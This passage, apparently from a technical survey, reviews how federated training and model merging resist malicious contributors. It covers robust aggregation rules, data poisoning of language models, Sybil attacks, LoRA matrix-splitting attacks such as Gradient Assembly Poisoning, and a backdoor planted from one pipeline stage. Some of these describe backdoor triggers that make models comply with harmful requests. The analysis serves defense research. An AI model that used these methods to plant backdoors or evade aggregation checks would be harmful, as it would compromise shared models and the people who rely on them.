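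The median excludes the backdoor only by discarding both honest skills too. This is consistent with the theorems, because for three models this dissimilar, even the tightest bound is loose enough for the result to be the base model.

Krum needs at least five contributors to handle one attacker. With three, it has no neighbors left to compare, so every score is zero. Comparing one more neighbor doesn't help, because all three vectors are equally far apart. Either way, the scores tie, and Krum picks the lowest-numbered contributor, even if that is the attacker.

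The geometric median does limit the effect of amplifying a vector. If the attacker amplifies the third vector to (0, 0, 30), the plain average becomes (1, 1, 10), but the geometric median moves only to about (1.44, 1.44, 1.22). However large the attacker makes the vector, the third entry of the result never exceeds 1.23. This would weaken an attack that relies on amplification, but it would do much less against BadMerging, which trains its backdoor to work at small coefficients.

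Looking for a central point among the models makes more sense when they all do the same job. *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) describes a system in which several hospitals separately train models to detect heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. The system computes the geometric median of these models, then uses each model's distance from that median to set its weight in the final average. This is meant to limit the effect of small or biased datasets and wrong labels. A model far from the others may well be worse in this setting, but distance doesn't indicate quality when the merged models have different skills.

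### Voting on signs

A popular merging method looks more like a robust rule than plain averaging does, because it takes a vote. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it to stop honest models from canceling each other out. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector, keeping the largest entries (20% of them in the standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
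3. Average only the entries with that sign, ignoring zeros, and multiply the result by a coefficient.

With the three vectors above, each weight has only one nonzero entry, and that entry wins the vote. The result is (3, 3, 3) before scaling. People use the method because it keeps every skill at full strength, but it also keeps the backdoor at full strength.

The coefficient can reduce all three together. Yadav and colleagues recommend 1 for users who can't tune it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9, and used 0.1 for its main experiments. A coefficient of 0.1 would give (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), but the user would have chosen it for accuracy, and it shrinks the honest skills just as much.

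When models do conflict, the vote favors whoever sends the value with the largest magnitude. If an attacker sends −10 alongside the four honest values used earlier, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the total is −5.8, so TIES chooses the negative sign. Only the attacker's value is negative, so TIES returns −10, while plain averaging would have returned −1.16.

How often the vote matters depends on the models. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared specialist models in pairs and looked at the weights where both had made some of their largest changes. In about 12% of those weights, the two changes had opposite signs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that signs agreed no more often than chance, so about half conflicted, and it describes the outcome in those cases as an arbitrary selection by magnitude. The vote gives no protection in weights that only the attacker's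 model changed much, because no other model has a large change there to oppose the backdoor.

An experiment described below supports this. When two of the six merged image models were backdoored, the attack success rate was 99.4% under TIES and 93.1% under plain averaging.

Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024), who adapted sign voting to federated learning in *FedSECA*, found that giving every contributor an equal vote is not enough either. They trained an image classifier with five contributors, two of them malicious. When the attackers sent a reversed copy of the honest average, equal votes left the model with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.02. Weighting each contributor's vote by how many other contributors' updates mostly agreed with theirs in sign raised the score to 0.82.

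The improved version, *FedSECA*, resisted the attacks it was tested against, but it still assumes an honest majority working on one task. It also caps each entry at the median size for that weight. For the three skill vectors that median is 0, so *FedSECA* would return the base model too.

### Defenses made for merging

Because comparing dissimilar models reveals so little, researchers have built defenses that look for signs of a backdoor instead. These defenses require data but not an honest majority.

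*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Defense-Aware Merging, which relies on the fact that a backdoored model tends to react to certain small disturbances of a picture much as it does to the real trigger. The method searches for such a disturbance for each task and uses it in place of the unknown trigger. It then learns two masks that mark weights to be reset to their base values, one for weights where the tasks interfere with each other and one for weights that react strongly to the disturbance. The user needs unlabeled pictures for each task but doesn't need to know which models are suspect.

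In the main test, two of the six image classifiers had backdoors, and both of these sorted satellite and aerial photographs. The results below are averages over those two tasks.

| Merging method | Attack success rate | Accuracy over all six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.1% | 71.5% |
| TIES | 99.4% | 74.6% |
| Fisher merging | 59.6% | 76.3% |
| Most accurate existing method | 70.8% | 85.9% |
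| Defense-Aware Merging | 64.5% | 85.2% |

The new defense reduces accuracy only slightly, but the attack still succeeds 64.5% of the time. Clean models gave the attacker's answer on 33.2% of the same inputs, so the defense removed only about a sixth of the excess that the best existing method had left above that baseline. On one of the two tasks, the backdoor worked 85.6% of the time. The defense still worked when four of the six models had backdoors, a majority that would defeat any rule based on comparison. The attack's success rate over the four affected tasks was 34.0%, compared with 44.5% under the same existing method, though merging alone had largely removed two of those four backdoors.

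A newer defense gets much better results. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, train one additional model whose only purpose is to counteract backdoors, and blend it into the merge:

new weights = base weights + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × anti-backdoor task vector

To train the new model, they take 10,000 ordinary photographs and split the merged model's features into those it needs for recognizing what a picture shows and those it doesn't. They search for an addition to the pictures that strongly activates the unneeded features, as a trigger would, and teach the new model to answer correctly despite it. They also train on blends of the two models' features, because the user will run a blend rather than the new model itself.

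Against BadMerging, this lowered the attack success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%, and two tasks accounted for most of that loss. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, while none of the other four tasks lost more than three points. Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to get past their own defense. It ties the backdoor's features to those of normal pictures, and it succeeded 2.4% of the time. In the same tests, subtracting a known backdoor, the simple defense Pawlak and colleagues proposed, left a success rate of 64.2% and cut accuracy to 42.9%.

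Both defenses are for image classifiers. For language models, attackers seem to be ahead. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a malicious model while simulating many possible merges, with random coefficients and the worst interference that other models might cause. In tests on more than 170 merged language models, one such model was enough to compromise the merged model under six merging methods. The attack raised the success rate from 20% to 100% for backdoors and from 20% to 80% for getting past refusals. The defenses tested either missed the attack or damaged the merged model too much for it to be useful.

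### Four to six hospitals

Institutions in a federated project all work on the same task and know who the others are, but there may be only a handful of them. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested the usual rules on real medical data on heart disease from four hospitals, breast cancer from six regions and skin lesion images from six centers. Each institution took a turn as the attacker.

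Simple counting rules out much of the choice in advance.

| Contributors | Attackers | Rules whose conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Median, geometric median, centered clipping; the trimmed mean becomes the median |
| 4 | 2 | None |
| 6 | 1 | All except Bulyan |
| 6 | 2 | Median, geometric median, centered clipping; the trimmed mean becomes the median |

The robust rules did not always help, even when the conditions were met. They helped with six contributors and one attacker. On the breast cancer data, plain averaging lost 8.8 points and the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On the skin pictures, plain averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. With four hospitals, the robust rules made almost no difference. Accuracy under attack was 64.3% with plain averaging and between 64.1% and 65.0% with the robust rules.

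In such a small group, much of the damage comes from losing a member's honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack by repeating each run without the attacker. When one of the two largest heart hospitals turned malicious, the median, the geometric median and centered clipping lost 15.0 to 19.1 points because its honest data were missing, and at most another 2.6 points because of the attack itself. These rules limited the damage from the attack, but no rule can replace the missing hospital's data.

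Robust rules also do harm when everyone is honest, by giving unusual contributors too little influence. In the heart study, they gave the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, about half to two thirds of an equal share of influence. Its 30 training patients differed from the rest. The largest skin center held more than half of the pictures but got less than half of an equal share under the median. Krum did worst because it uses only one contributor's update. On the skin pictures, it scored 23.2% with no attack, compared with 49.6% for plain averaging. Centered clipping was the exception, with almost no loss.

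An average result can hide harm to one participant. In one attack on the heart hospitals, the attacker stayed one standard deviation from the honest average, much as Baruch and colleagues had proposed. This was the mildest attack overall, but the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median, compared with almost nothing under plain averaging.

Giving larger hospitals more weight improves accuracy when everyone is honest, but it can remove the protection that an honest majority of hospitals provides. One skin center held 53.4% of the training pictures. With more than half the weight, it always determined the median weighted by the amount of data, so the rule copied its update and ignored the other five, even without an attack. The geometric median, weighted in the same way, behaved similarly. When that center attacked, the damage beyond the loss of its data was 25.1 points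 for the weighted median, compared with 3.8 for the unweighted median and 3.0 for a trimmed mean that discarded extreme values before applying the weights.

These experiments used simple models, mostly linear ones, and attacks on accuracy. They don't measure backdoors, and a backdoor needs a smaller push.

### Honest contributors with poisoned data

In the cases so far, every contributor was either honest or malicious. Zhao and colleagues studied a group with no malicious contributors. An outsider publishes poisoned examples, and the contributors unknowingly include them in their training data, then follow the procedure faithfully.

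Ten contributors fine-tuned the open-weight models Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer general knowledge questions, using LoRA adapters of rank 4. The backdoor trigger was either the common word "Firstly" or a few meaningless letters. All ten contributors had similar data, so the premise that honest contributors are similar held about as well as it ever does.

When poisoned examples were spread evenly over all ten, poisoning 2% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 70% of the time. The success rate leveled off near 95% once at least 6% of the data was poisoned. With 10% poisoned, it was between 92.8% and 99.5% for both models, two sets of questions and both kinds of trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

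This happens because the poisoned examples all teach the same thing, so each affected contributor's update contains a small push in the same direction, towards the backdoor. These pushes add up when the server combines the updates. Zhao and colleagues measured the push by comparing the average update of affected contributors with that of clean ones. It grew quickly in the early rounds, peaked, and then faded, because a model that has learned the backdoor has little left to learn from the poisoned examples. By then, affected and clean updates look much alike. A server couldn't use this measurement to detect poisoning, since it would need to know in advance which contributors were affected.

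Both the number of affected contributors and the amount of poison mattered. At a constant 10% poison ratio, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one contributor in ten was affected, but more than 60% of the time when four in ten were.

Zhao and colleagues then tried Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL as defenses. FreqFed looks for suspicious updates by analyzing their frequency components. FoundationFL adds artificial updates to the real ones and combines them all with a robust rule such as the median.

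| Defense | Fewer than half of contributors affected | More than half affected |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Success stays near zero | Fails |
| FreqFed | Success stays near zero | Fails |
| FoundationFL with a median | Success rises with the number affected | Fails |

The paper's abstract calls existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but these results don support a claim that strong. Two of the three defenses worked well while affected contributors were a minority, though they lowered accuracy by 1% to 2%. These rules treat an honest contributor with poisoned data much like a malicious one, so the usual limit of one half applies to the two groups combined. The difference between Krum and the median-based method is also plausible, because Krum adopts one whole update, which can come from a clean contributor, while a median shifts a little whenever several contributors'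 updates are skewed in the same direction.

Nothing keeps affected contributors in the minority. To corrupt half of a group of hospitals directly, an attacker has to break into half of them, but poisoning one popular dataset reaches everyone who uses it. If all ten contributors train on the same poisoned collection, the honest average itself contains the backdoor, so even a robust rule that recovered that average perfectly would return a backdoored model.

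Similar data probably helped Krum here as well. If the contributors had worked on different subjects, clean updates would have differed more, and a poisoned one would have stood out less.

### How little poison is enough

The percentage of poisoned data may also understate the risk as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

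Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, so the result doesn't transfer directly to federated runs. If it did hold there, adding honest contributors with clean data would not dilute the poison under plain averaging. The attacker would need the same few hundred documents, whether they reached ten contributors or a thousand. A robust rule would do better in the larger group, because 250 documents could affect at most 250 of the thousand contributors.

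Poison can also be split between stages of training. A chat model usually learns first from example answers and then from preferences, pairs of answers with one marked as better. The two datasets often come from different sources, so different people may check them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the effect of a little poison in both datasets with the same trigger, a sentence that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

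| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

These figures are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs. The first percentage is a share of only the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse, so 0.5% is about 22 examples in a training set of 24,500.

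The first row is the most misleading for a defender, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples had given a success rate of more than 90%, which the clean training cut to almost zero. But a small amount of poison in the second dataset brought the backdoor back more easily than it could have planted a new one.

The effect was more pronounced with PPO, an older method that trains a separate reward model on the preferences and uses it to score the chat model's answers. Poisoning either dataset alone had little effect, even with 5% of preference pairs altered, but poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, though not the smallest.

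The strong results in these cases, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as collaboration, require one attacker or several who agree on a trigger. When independent attackers used different triggers, the later stage dominated and the earlier backdoor gained little. Adding a clean stage of direct preference optimization between the other two largely suppressed the first backdoor. Still, a project that tests each dataset separately could approve both and end up with a poisoned model. Counting malicious contributors at each stage might not reveal the problem either, because they could be a tiny minority in both.

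### False identities

All the limits on malicious contributors are expressed in numbers of contributors, but on the internet one person can pose as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave this problem its name, showed that a network can't prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

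Suppose a federated run has ten honest contributors and anyone can sign up. If an attacker opens three accounts, bringing the total to 13, that is already too many for Bulyan. Eight attacker accounts are too many for Krum, and ten are too many for the medians. Rules that need an upper limit on the number of attackers are more vulnerable, because the server has to choose that limit without knowing how many people control the accounts. For example, if the server trims two values from each end, an attacker who opens a third account can get a value past the trimming.

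An attacker can also abandon each account after a few rounds and join under a new name. Worker momentum relies on each contributor's record over many rounds, and none of these accounts lasts long enough to build one.

When influence depends on the amount of data, an attacker may be able to gain it by overstating that amount, without opening extra accounts. Malkani assumes that hospitals report their number of patients truthfully, and notes that inflated numbers would break the weighted rules sooner. Benjamin and colleagues weight all contributors equally because they consider self-reported sizes unreliable. But with equal weights, a person can gain influence by opening more accounts, so a project with open sign-up has to choose between trusting people's claims about their data and trusting that each account belongs to a different person.

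#### Making accounts expensive

One remedy for fake accounts is to make every account prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computing problem. Douceur showed that someone with n times the resources of the weakest participant can still pass as n participants. All accounts must also be tested at the same time, or one machine can take the tests in turn for any number of them. In a training project, the difference in resources between participants is large. If one home graphics card is enough to take part, a person who rents 100 can appear as 100 volunteers.

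A stake works in a similar way. Each contributor deposits money, which the project keeps if it catches them cheating. With a deposit of $100, an attacker needs $1,000 to match ten honest contributors and $100,000 to match 1,000. If influence is proportional to the deposit, splitting the money among more accounts doesn't help the attacker. The defense then assumes that honest contributors hold most of the money, rather than that most contributors are honest. As in the hospital study, anyone who holds more than half of the total controls the weighted median.

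A deposit deters only those who expect to be caught. Sabotage that ruins the model's accuracy may be noticed in time, but a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and by then the attacker may have withdrawn the deposit. A high deposit also keeps out honest volunteers, so an attacker needs fewer accounts to outnumber those who remain.

#### Checking people

Identity checks address the problem more directly. If a trusted organization confirms that each account belongs to a different person or institution, an attacker has to recruit, bribe or impersonate real people. The organization serves as the central authority that Douceur argued is necessary, and everyone has to rely on it. Volunteers also lose their anonymity, which some may value more than the project.

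An invitation system shares the work of checking newcomers among the members. It keeps out strangers, but one careless invitation can let in an attacker, who can then invite any number of fake accounts. Requiring several members to vouch for each newcomer helps only until the attacker controls that many accounts, which can then vouch for the rest. A project can limit the harm by giving each member few invitations and recording who invited whom, so that when it finds a bad account it can also remove every account that joined through it.

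These measures can make a malicious majority harder to assemble, but many backdoors don't need one. In *Attack of the Tails*, attackers supplied about 1% of the updates, the same share as one verified member of a group of 100. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a perfect identity check would have admitted all ten contributors because they were all honest.

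## When LoRA matrices are checked separately but act together

In federated fine-tuning with LoRA, each contributor sends two thin matrices, B and A, and the model changes by their product, BA. Many servers check and combine the B matrices and the A matrices separately, so an attacker may be able to send a normal-looking B and a normal-looking A whose product is harmful. A robust rule that compares the matrices separately therefore guarantees nothing about the model, even with a large, verified honest majority. Unlike the colluding adapters described earlier, which needed two contributions to do damage, this attack would need only one.

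### Why servers average the matrices separately

The change that the server should make to the model is the average of the contributors' products:

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ) / n

FedIT, an early system that *SeFoRA* (2026) describes, instead applies ordinary federated averaging to each matrix. The model then changes by the product of the averages:

(B₁ + … + Bₙ)/n × (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n

Servers do this because contributors need a B and an A to continue training in the next round. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that a server could average the products but couldn't split the result back into the two matrices. More precisely, it can't do so without loss, because the average of ten rank-8 products can have a rank of up to 80, which is more than one pair of rank-8 matrices can represent.

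With two contributors, the product of the averages is

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine one contributor's B with the other's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that these terms match nothing either contributor learned, because the two matrices in each were trained on different data. The correct average differs from this result by ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂), so the error is zero if the contributors have the same B or the same A. Otherwise it builds up over the rounds and slows learning, according to *CFLoRA* (2026).

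### An example with one number per matrix

Suppose B and A are single numbers. Three honest contributors send the pairs (2, 0.5), (0.5, 2) and (1, 1), so each proposes a change of BA = 1. An attacker sends (2, 2). Both numbers are within the honest contributors' range of 0.5 to 2, but their product is 4.

| What the server does | Change with the three honest contributors | Change with the attacker added |
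|---|---|---|
| Averages B and A separately, then multiplies | 1.36 | 1.89 |
| Takes the medians of B and A separately, then multiplies | 1 | 2.25 |
| Averages the products | 1 | 1.75 |
| Takes the median of the products | 1 | 1 |

Averaging B and A separately gives the wrong answer even without an attacker, because both averages are 3.5/3 = 1.17 and their product is 1.36 instead of 1. With the attacker, the separate medians do worse than plain averaging. They still satisfy the theorem for B and for A, but the theorem does not cover their product. A robust rule applied to the products would have to return exactly 1, because the honest products have no variance.

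The honest pairs look different although they produce the same update. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes this as a general property of LoRA. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so every update can be written as infinitely many pairs. Honest contributors can therefore submit different matrices for the same update, which makes an attacker's matrices harder to detect. Averaging the matrices separately can even cancel the update. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a product of 1 but average to (0, 0).

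The example exaggerates the problem. In an ordinary run, all contributors start each round from the same B and A and train only briefly, so their matrices don't drift this far apart.

### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker controls a minority of the contributors and knows how the server combines the matrices, but can't see anyone else's data. The malicious contributors don't need to coordinate.

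Before the run, the attacker trains a target adapter that gives wrong answers on chosen subjects. In each round, the malicious contributors send matrices that pull the averages of B and A slightly towards the target. They limit how far each matrix moves from its previous version and how far it lies from the average, using estimates based on what the server sends out.

In the experiments, two of ten contributors were malicious, and the server combined updates by plain averaging. The training data came from a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers. Two detectors, a limit on the size of each matrix and a method called Spectral Signatures, caught none of the malicious updates. A third, FoolsGold, which looks for contributors whose updates are suspiciously alike, caught 1.2% of them.

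The table compares the models with and without the attack. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, so a higher value usually means less fluent writing.

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Answers with malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
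| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0% → 0.7% |

In the paper's introduction, LLaMA-13B's BLEU score falls from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the detailed results, used here, it rises from 0.77 to 0.83. Some of the paper's other headline figures sound more dramatic than they are. For example, an 833% increase in corrupted answers from LLaMA-7B is a rise from 0.8% to 7.6% on questions about geography and engineering.

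The attack made most of the models write worse and more biased text. Dong and colleagues didn't report how often a trigger produced a planted answer, so they did not demonstrate a triggered backdoor.

The experiments also don't show how much of the attack's success comes from averaging the matrices separately. Baruch and colleagues showed that a small malicious change repeated every round can get past checks on ordinary updates too. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a server that checks the products of the matrices. Dong and colleagues suggest this check as a defense but did not test it.

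### An attack that doesn't rely on separate checks

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe an attack and represent each update in their formulas as a single list of all the entries of the product BA. A server therefore would not stop the attack just by checking products.

The attackers in this study know more than those in the previous one. They see the updates of some honest contributors and know the server's limits on distance and similarity. They build a graph of which weights tend to change together in the honest updates. A small neural network uses this graph to generate a malicious update with a similar pattern. The attackers then adjust that update to increase the shared model's error while staying within the server's limits.

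Cai and colleagues tested this with five honest and two malicious contributors over 50 rounds. The models were small, with 67 million to 500 million parameters, and sorted texts by topic. On a set of questions covering ten topics, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.3% for DistilBERT, from 64.0% to 49.1% for Pythia and from 68.3% to 53.9% for Qwen2.5. The largest reported drop was 26%, for Pythia on news stories.

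The malicious updates had about the same distances and similarities as the honest ones. Updates made with Baruch and colleagues' method stood out in the same tests because they were too close to the average and too similar to the others. These results are good evidence that the new attack can evade simple distance and similarity checks, but the study did not test it against Krum or a median.

This attack also damages ordinary answers and needs no trigger. In one case, the model classified a business story about Wal-Mart and gas prices as world news and gave a fluent but wrong explanation. Anyone who measured accuracy on clean examples would notice a 15-point drop.

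The study also roughly tests the idea, suggested by Hoang's theorem, that training fewer weights makes a model safer. The results are mixed. Under attack, DistilBERT's accuracy was 63.3% with a rank-8 adapter and 52.6% when all its weights were trainable, but Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 53.9% at rank 8 to 60.2% at rank 256.

### Combining the products

The server can restore the third premise most directly by applying a robust rule to the products of B and A. The theorems then cover the numbers that change the model, but the server loses some of LoRA's savings. For the earlier rank-8 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the product has 256 times as many numbers as B and A together.

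Some rules can avoid most of this cost. Krum needs only the distances between updates, and the server can calculate those from the thin matrices. The inner product of two updates is

⟨BᵢAᵢ, BⱼAⱼ⟩ = sum of all entries of (BᵢᵀBⱼ) ∘ (AᵢAⱼᵀ)

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. At rank 8, both matrices in parentheses are only 8 × 8. The coordinate-wise median has no such shortcut because it needs every entry of every product.

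The server must then turn the result back into a B and an A. Krum selects one contributor's update, so the server can return that contributor's pair. After averaging products, the server must either accept a higher rank or discard the weakest components. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reports that cutting the average back to the original rank kept 94.6% of its singular-value energy, a measure of the change's overall strength. The discarded components add to the error that the theorem already allows.

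Other methods make the average exact:

- FLoRA stacks the contributors' matrices instead of averaging them, which preserves every product but increases the rank.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages B and A separately and adds the leftover error to the model's frozen weights. According to *SeFoRA*, this requires more computation and communication, and the method has no proof of convergence.
- GLoRA, the method that Chen, Liu and Zhu propose, expresses all updates in a shared low-rank form. The average is exact if the server's rank is at least the sum of the contributors' ranks.

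These methods were designed for accuracy, and none of them replaces a robust rule. In the one-number example, the exact average is still 1.75 when the attacker is included.

### Freezing one matrix

FFA-LoRA fixes A at its random starting value, and contributors train and send only B. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) explains that this makes the averaging exact and halves the communication. If A is fixed at 1 in the one-number example, an attacker who wants a product of 4 has to send a B of 4, which a robust rule can compare directly with the honest values of 1.

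The guarantee for B then also applies to the product, with little loss. Multiplying by A can stretch some directions more than others, which multiplies the proved κ by at most the square of the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. For a random 8 × 4096 matrix, this raises κ by at most about 20%.

*FedRot-LoRA* (2026) warns that freezing one matrix may slow training and limit what the model can learn. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proposes alternating between the two matrices, which relaxes that limit while keeping one matrix the same for everyone in each round. Converting factors to products then depends on a trained matrix, which may stretch directions much less evenly than a random one. *CFLoRA* uses a shared mask to decide which parts of B and A may change, which also makes separate averaging exact.

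### Checking the products but averaging the matrices

Dong and colleagues suggest that servers check each contributor's product, which would catch the pair (2, 2). But if the server still averages B and A separately, two attackers can pass the check by sending (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) alongside the three honest pairs. All five products are 1, but the averages of B and A are both 2.72, so the model changes by their product, 7.4. The server would have to check the separate matrices as well, and even that would only be a detector, without the guarantee of a robust rule.

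In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate check. The server calculates every product and groups each contributor with those whose updates are most similar. These groups form a hypergraph, in which one link can join several contributors. A small neural network learns to reconstruct the groups, and the server gives less weight to contributors who fit them poorly or whose position has changed since the last round. It then uses these weights to average B and A separately, so even if it gave the attacker in the one-number example no weight, the result would be 1.36 instead of 1.

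The tests again used five honest contributors, two malicious ones and the task of sorting texts by topic. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 rounds of training under attack.

| Model and dataset | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | *FLTrust* | Hypergraph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), news | 85.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion), news | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
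| Qwen2.5, questions | 54.1% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2, questions | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 66.5% |

The new method was the most accurate in every case, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 points over the next best. On the news data, it reduced the attackers' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest contributors. The comparison has no run without attackers, so it doesn't show how much damage remained. The final models' classifications were also up to 44% less uncertain than those from the next-best defense, but a classification with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

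The method requires a lot of computation for a detector. At rank 8, calculating one contributor's product for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix takes about 134 million multiplications, and the server also trains its neural network in every round. The server therefore does much of the computation needed to combine products without getting the guarantee.

### A graph defense tested on real backdoors

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler graph method on triggered backdoors in models of about seven billion parameters. The method assumes that attackers with the same goal send more similar updates than honest contributors with different data. The server links contributors whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each one's position in the resulting graph with three numbers, and excludes those outside the main cluster. That cluster must contain more than half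 of the contributors, so the method still needs an honest majority.

In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with four attackers among ten contributors, the graph method caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. The tests used five backdoors that made the model insult the user. These worked on 44% to 92% of triggered inputs under plain averaging and never worked with the graph method. Some other backdoors partly survived, including one that made the same model refuse ordinary requests and still worked 18% of the time.

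In a separate comparison, attacks still succeeded 47% to 91% of the time against RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. This failure can be explained without separate averaging. With four attackers among ten, the proved κ for the geometric median is 36, so the theorem would guarantee very little even if the server compared the matrix products.

The graph method works less well against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice submitting similar updates. It caught only 30% to 40% of such attackers and wrongly excluded about 10% of honest contributors. A lone attacker's backdoor was also weaker, with an average success rate of about 10% under plain averaging, although one kind reached 37%. Attackers who deliberately vary their updates might also evade detection.

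Another detector, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), uses a classifier trained to recognize malicious LoRA updates. It requires contributors to start from the same random values as the classifier's training examples, and it may become less reliable as the shared model changes.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on the third premise |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule applied to products | Larger matrices for some rules, and some loss if the server cuts the rank | Restores it, apart from the error from cutting |
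| One frozen matrix, with a robust rule for the other | A less flexible adapter | Restores it |
| Exact averaging of products | Higher rank, more communication or more computation | Compares the right numbers but needs a robust rule |
| Product check before separate averaging | Extra computation | Adds a detector |
| Hypergraph method | Full products and a neural network trained every round | Adds a detector |
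| *FedGraph* | About 20% more time per round with 50 contributors | Adds a detector |

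## When contributors share activations or written answers instead of updates

A robust aggregation rule compares several proposals for the same weights, but some forms of decentralized post-training don't produce any. In a pipeline, each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next machine. In reinforcement learning, participants can exchange written answers and calculate their own updates from them. In these cases the theorems' third premise, that the rule examines what changes the model, doesn't hold, so projects have to check strangers' work in other ways.

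### Splitting a model into a pipeline

Training a large model takes more memory than a consumer graphics card has, so volunteers can divide the layers among themselves. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each machine holds a group of neighboring layers called a stage. The first stage turns text into activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each later stage processes the activations it receives and sends on its own. At the end, the system measures the error in the model's prediction and sends a signal back through the stages. This signal, called an activation gradient, shows how each machine's activations should have differed, and the machine uses it to update its layers.

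Suppose one machine doubles a number and the next triples the result. For an input of 1, the machines output 2 and 6. Both outputs are correct, but their average or median is meaningless because they come from different steps. If the first machine wrongly outputs 5, the second correctly triples it to 15, and an observer who sees only the 15 can't tell which machine was at fault.

Larger projects assign several machines to each stage. These machines process different examples, then average their updates. A robust rule can replace that average, but it can't combine the machines' activations, because the next stage needs the activations for each example separately.

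### A backdoor planted from one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker who holds a single middle stage can plant a backdoor in the whole model. The attacker can't see the model's input or output text and can't alter the training data, so screening the data wouldn't detect the attack.

Like the merging attacks, this attack uses a backdoor vector. Before the joint training, the attacker takes the public base model, freezes every stage except the one they expect to hold, and trains that stage so that the model complies with harmful requests that contain a trigger word. The attacker then subtracts the original stage's weights from the trained stage's weights to get the vector. During the joint training, they add a tenth of the vector to their stage every 25 steps, so all of it is in place after 250 steps.

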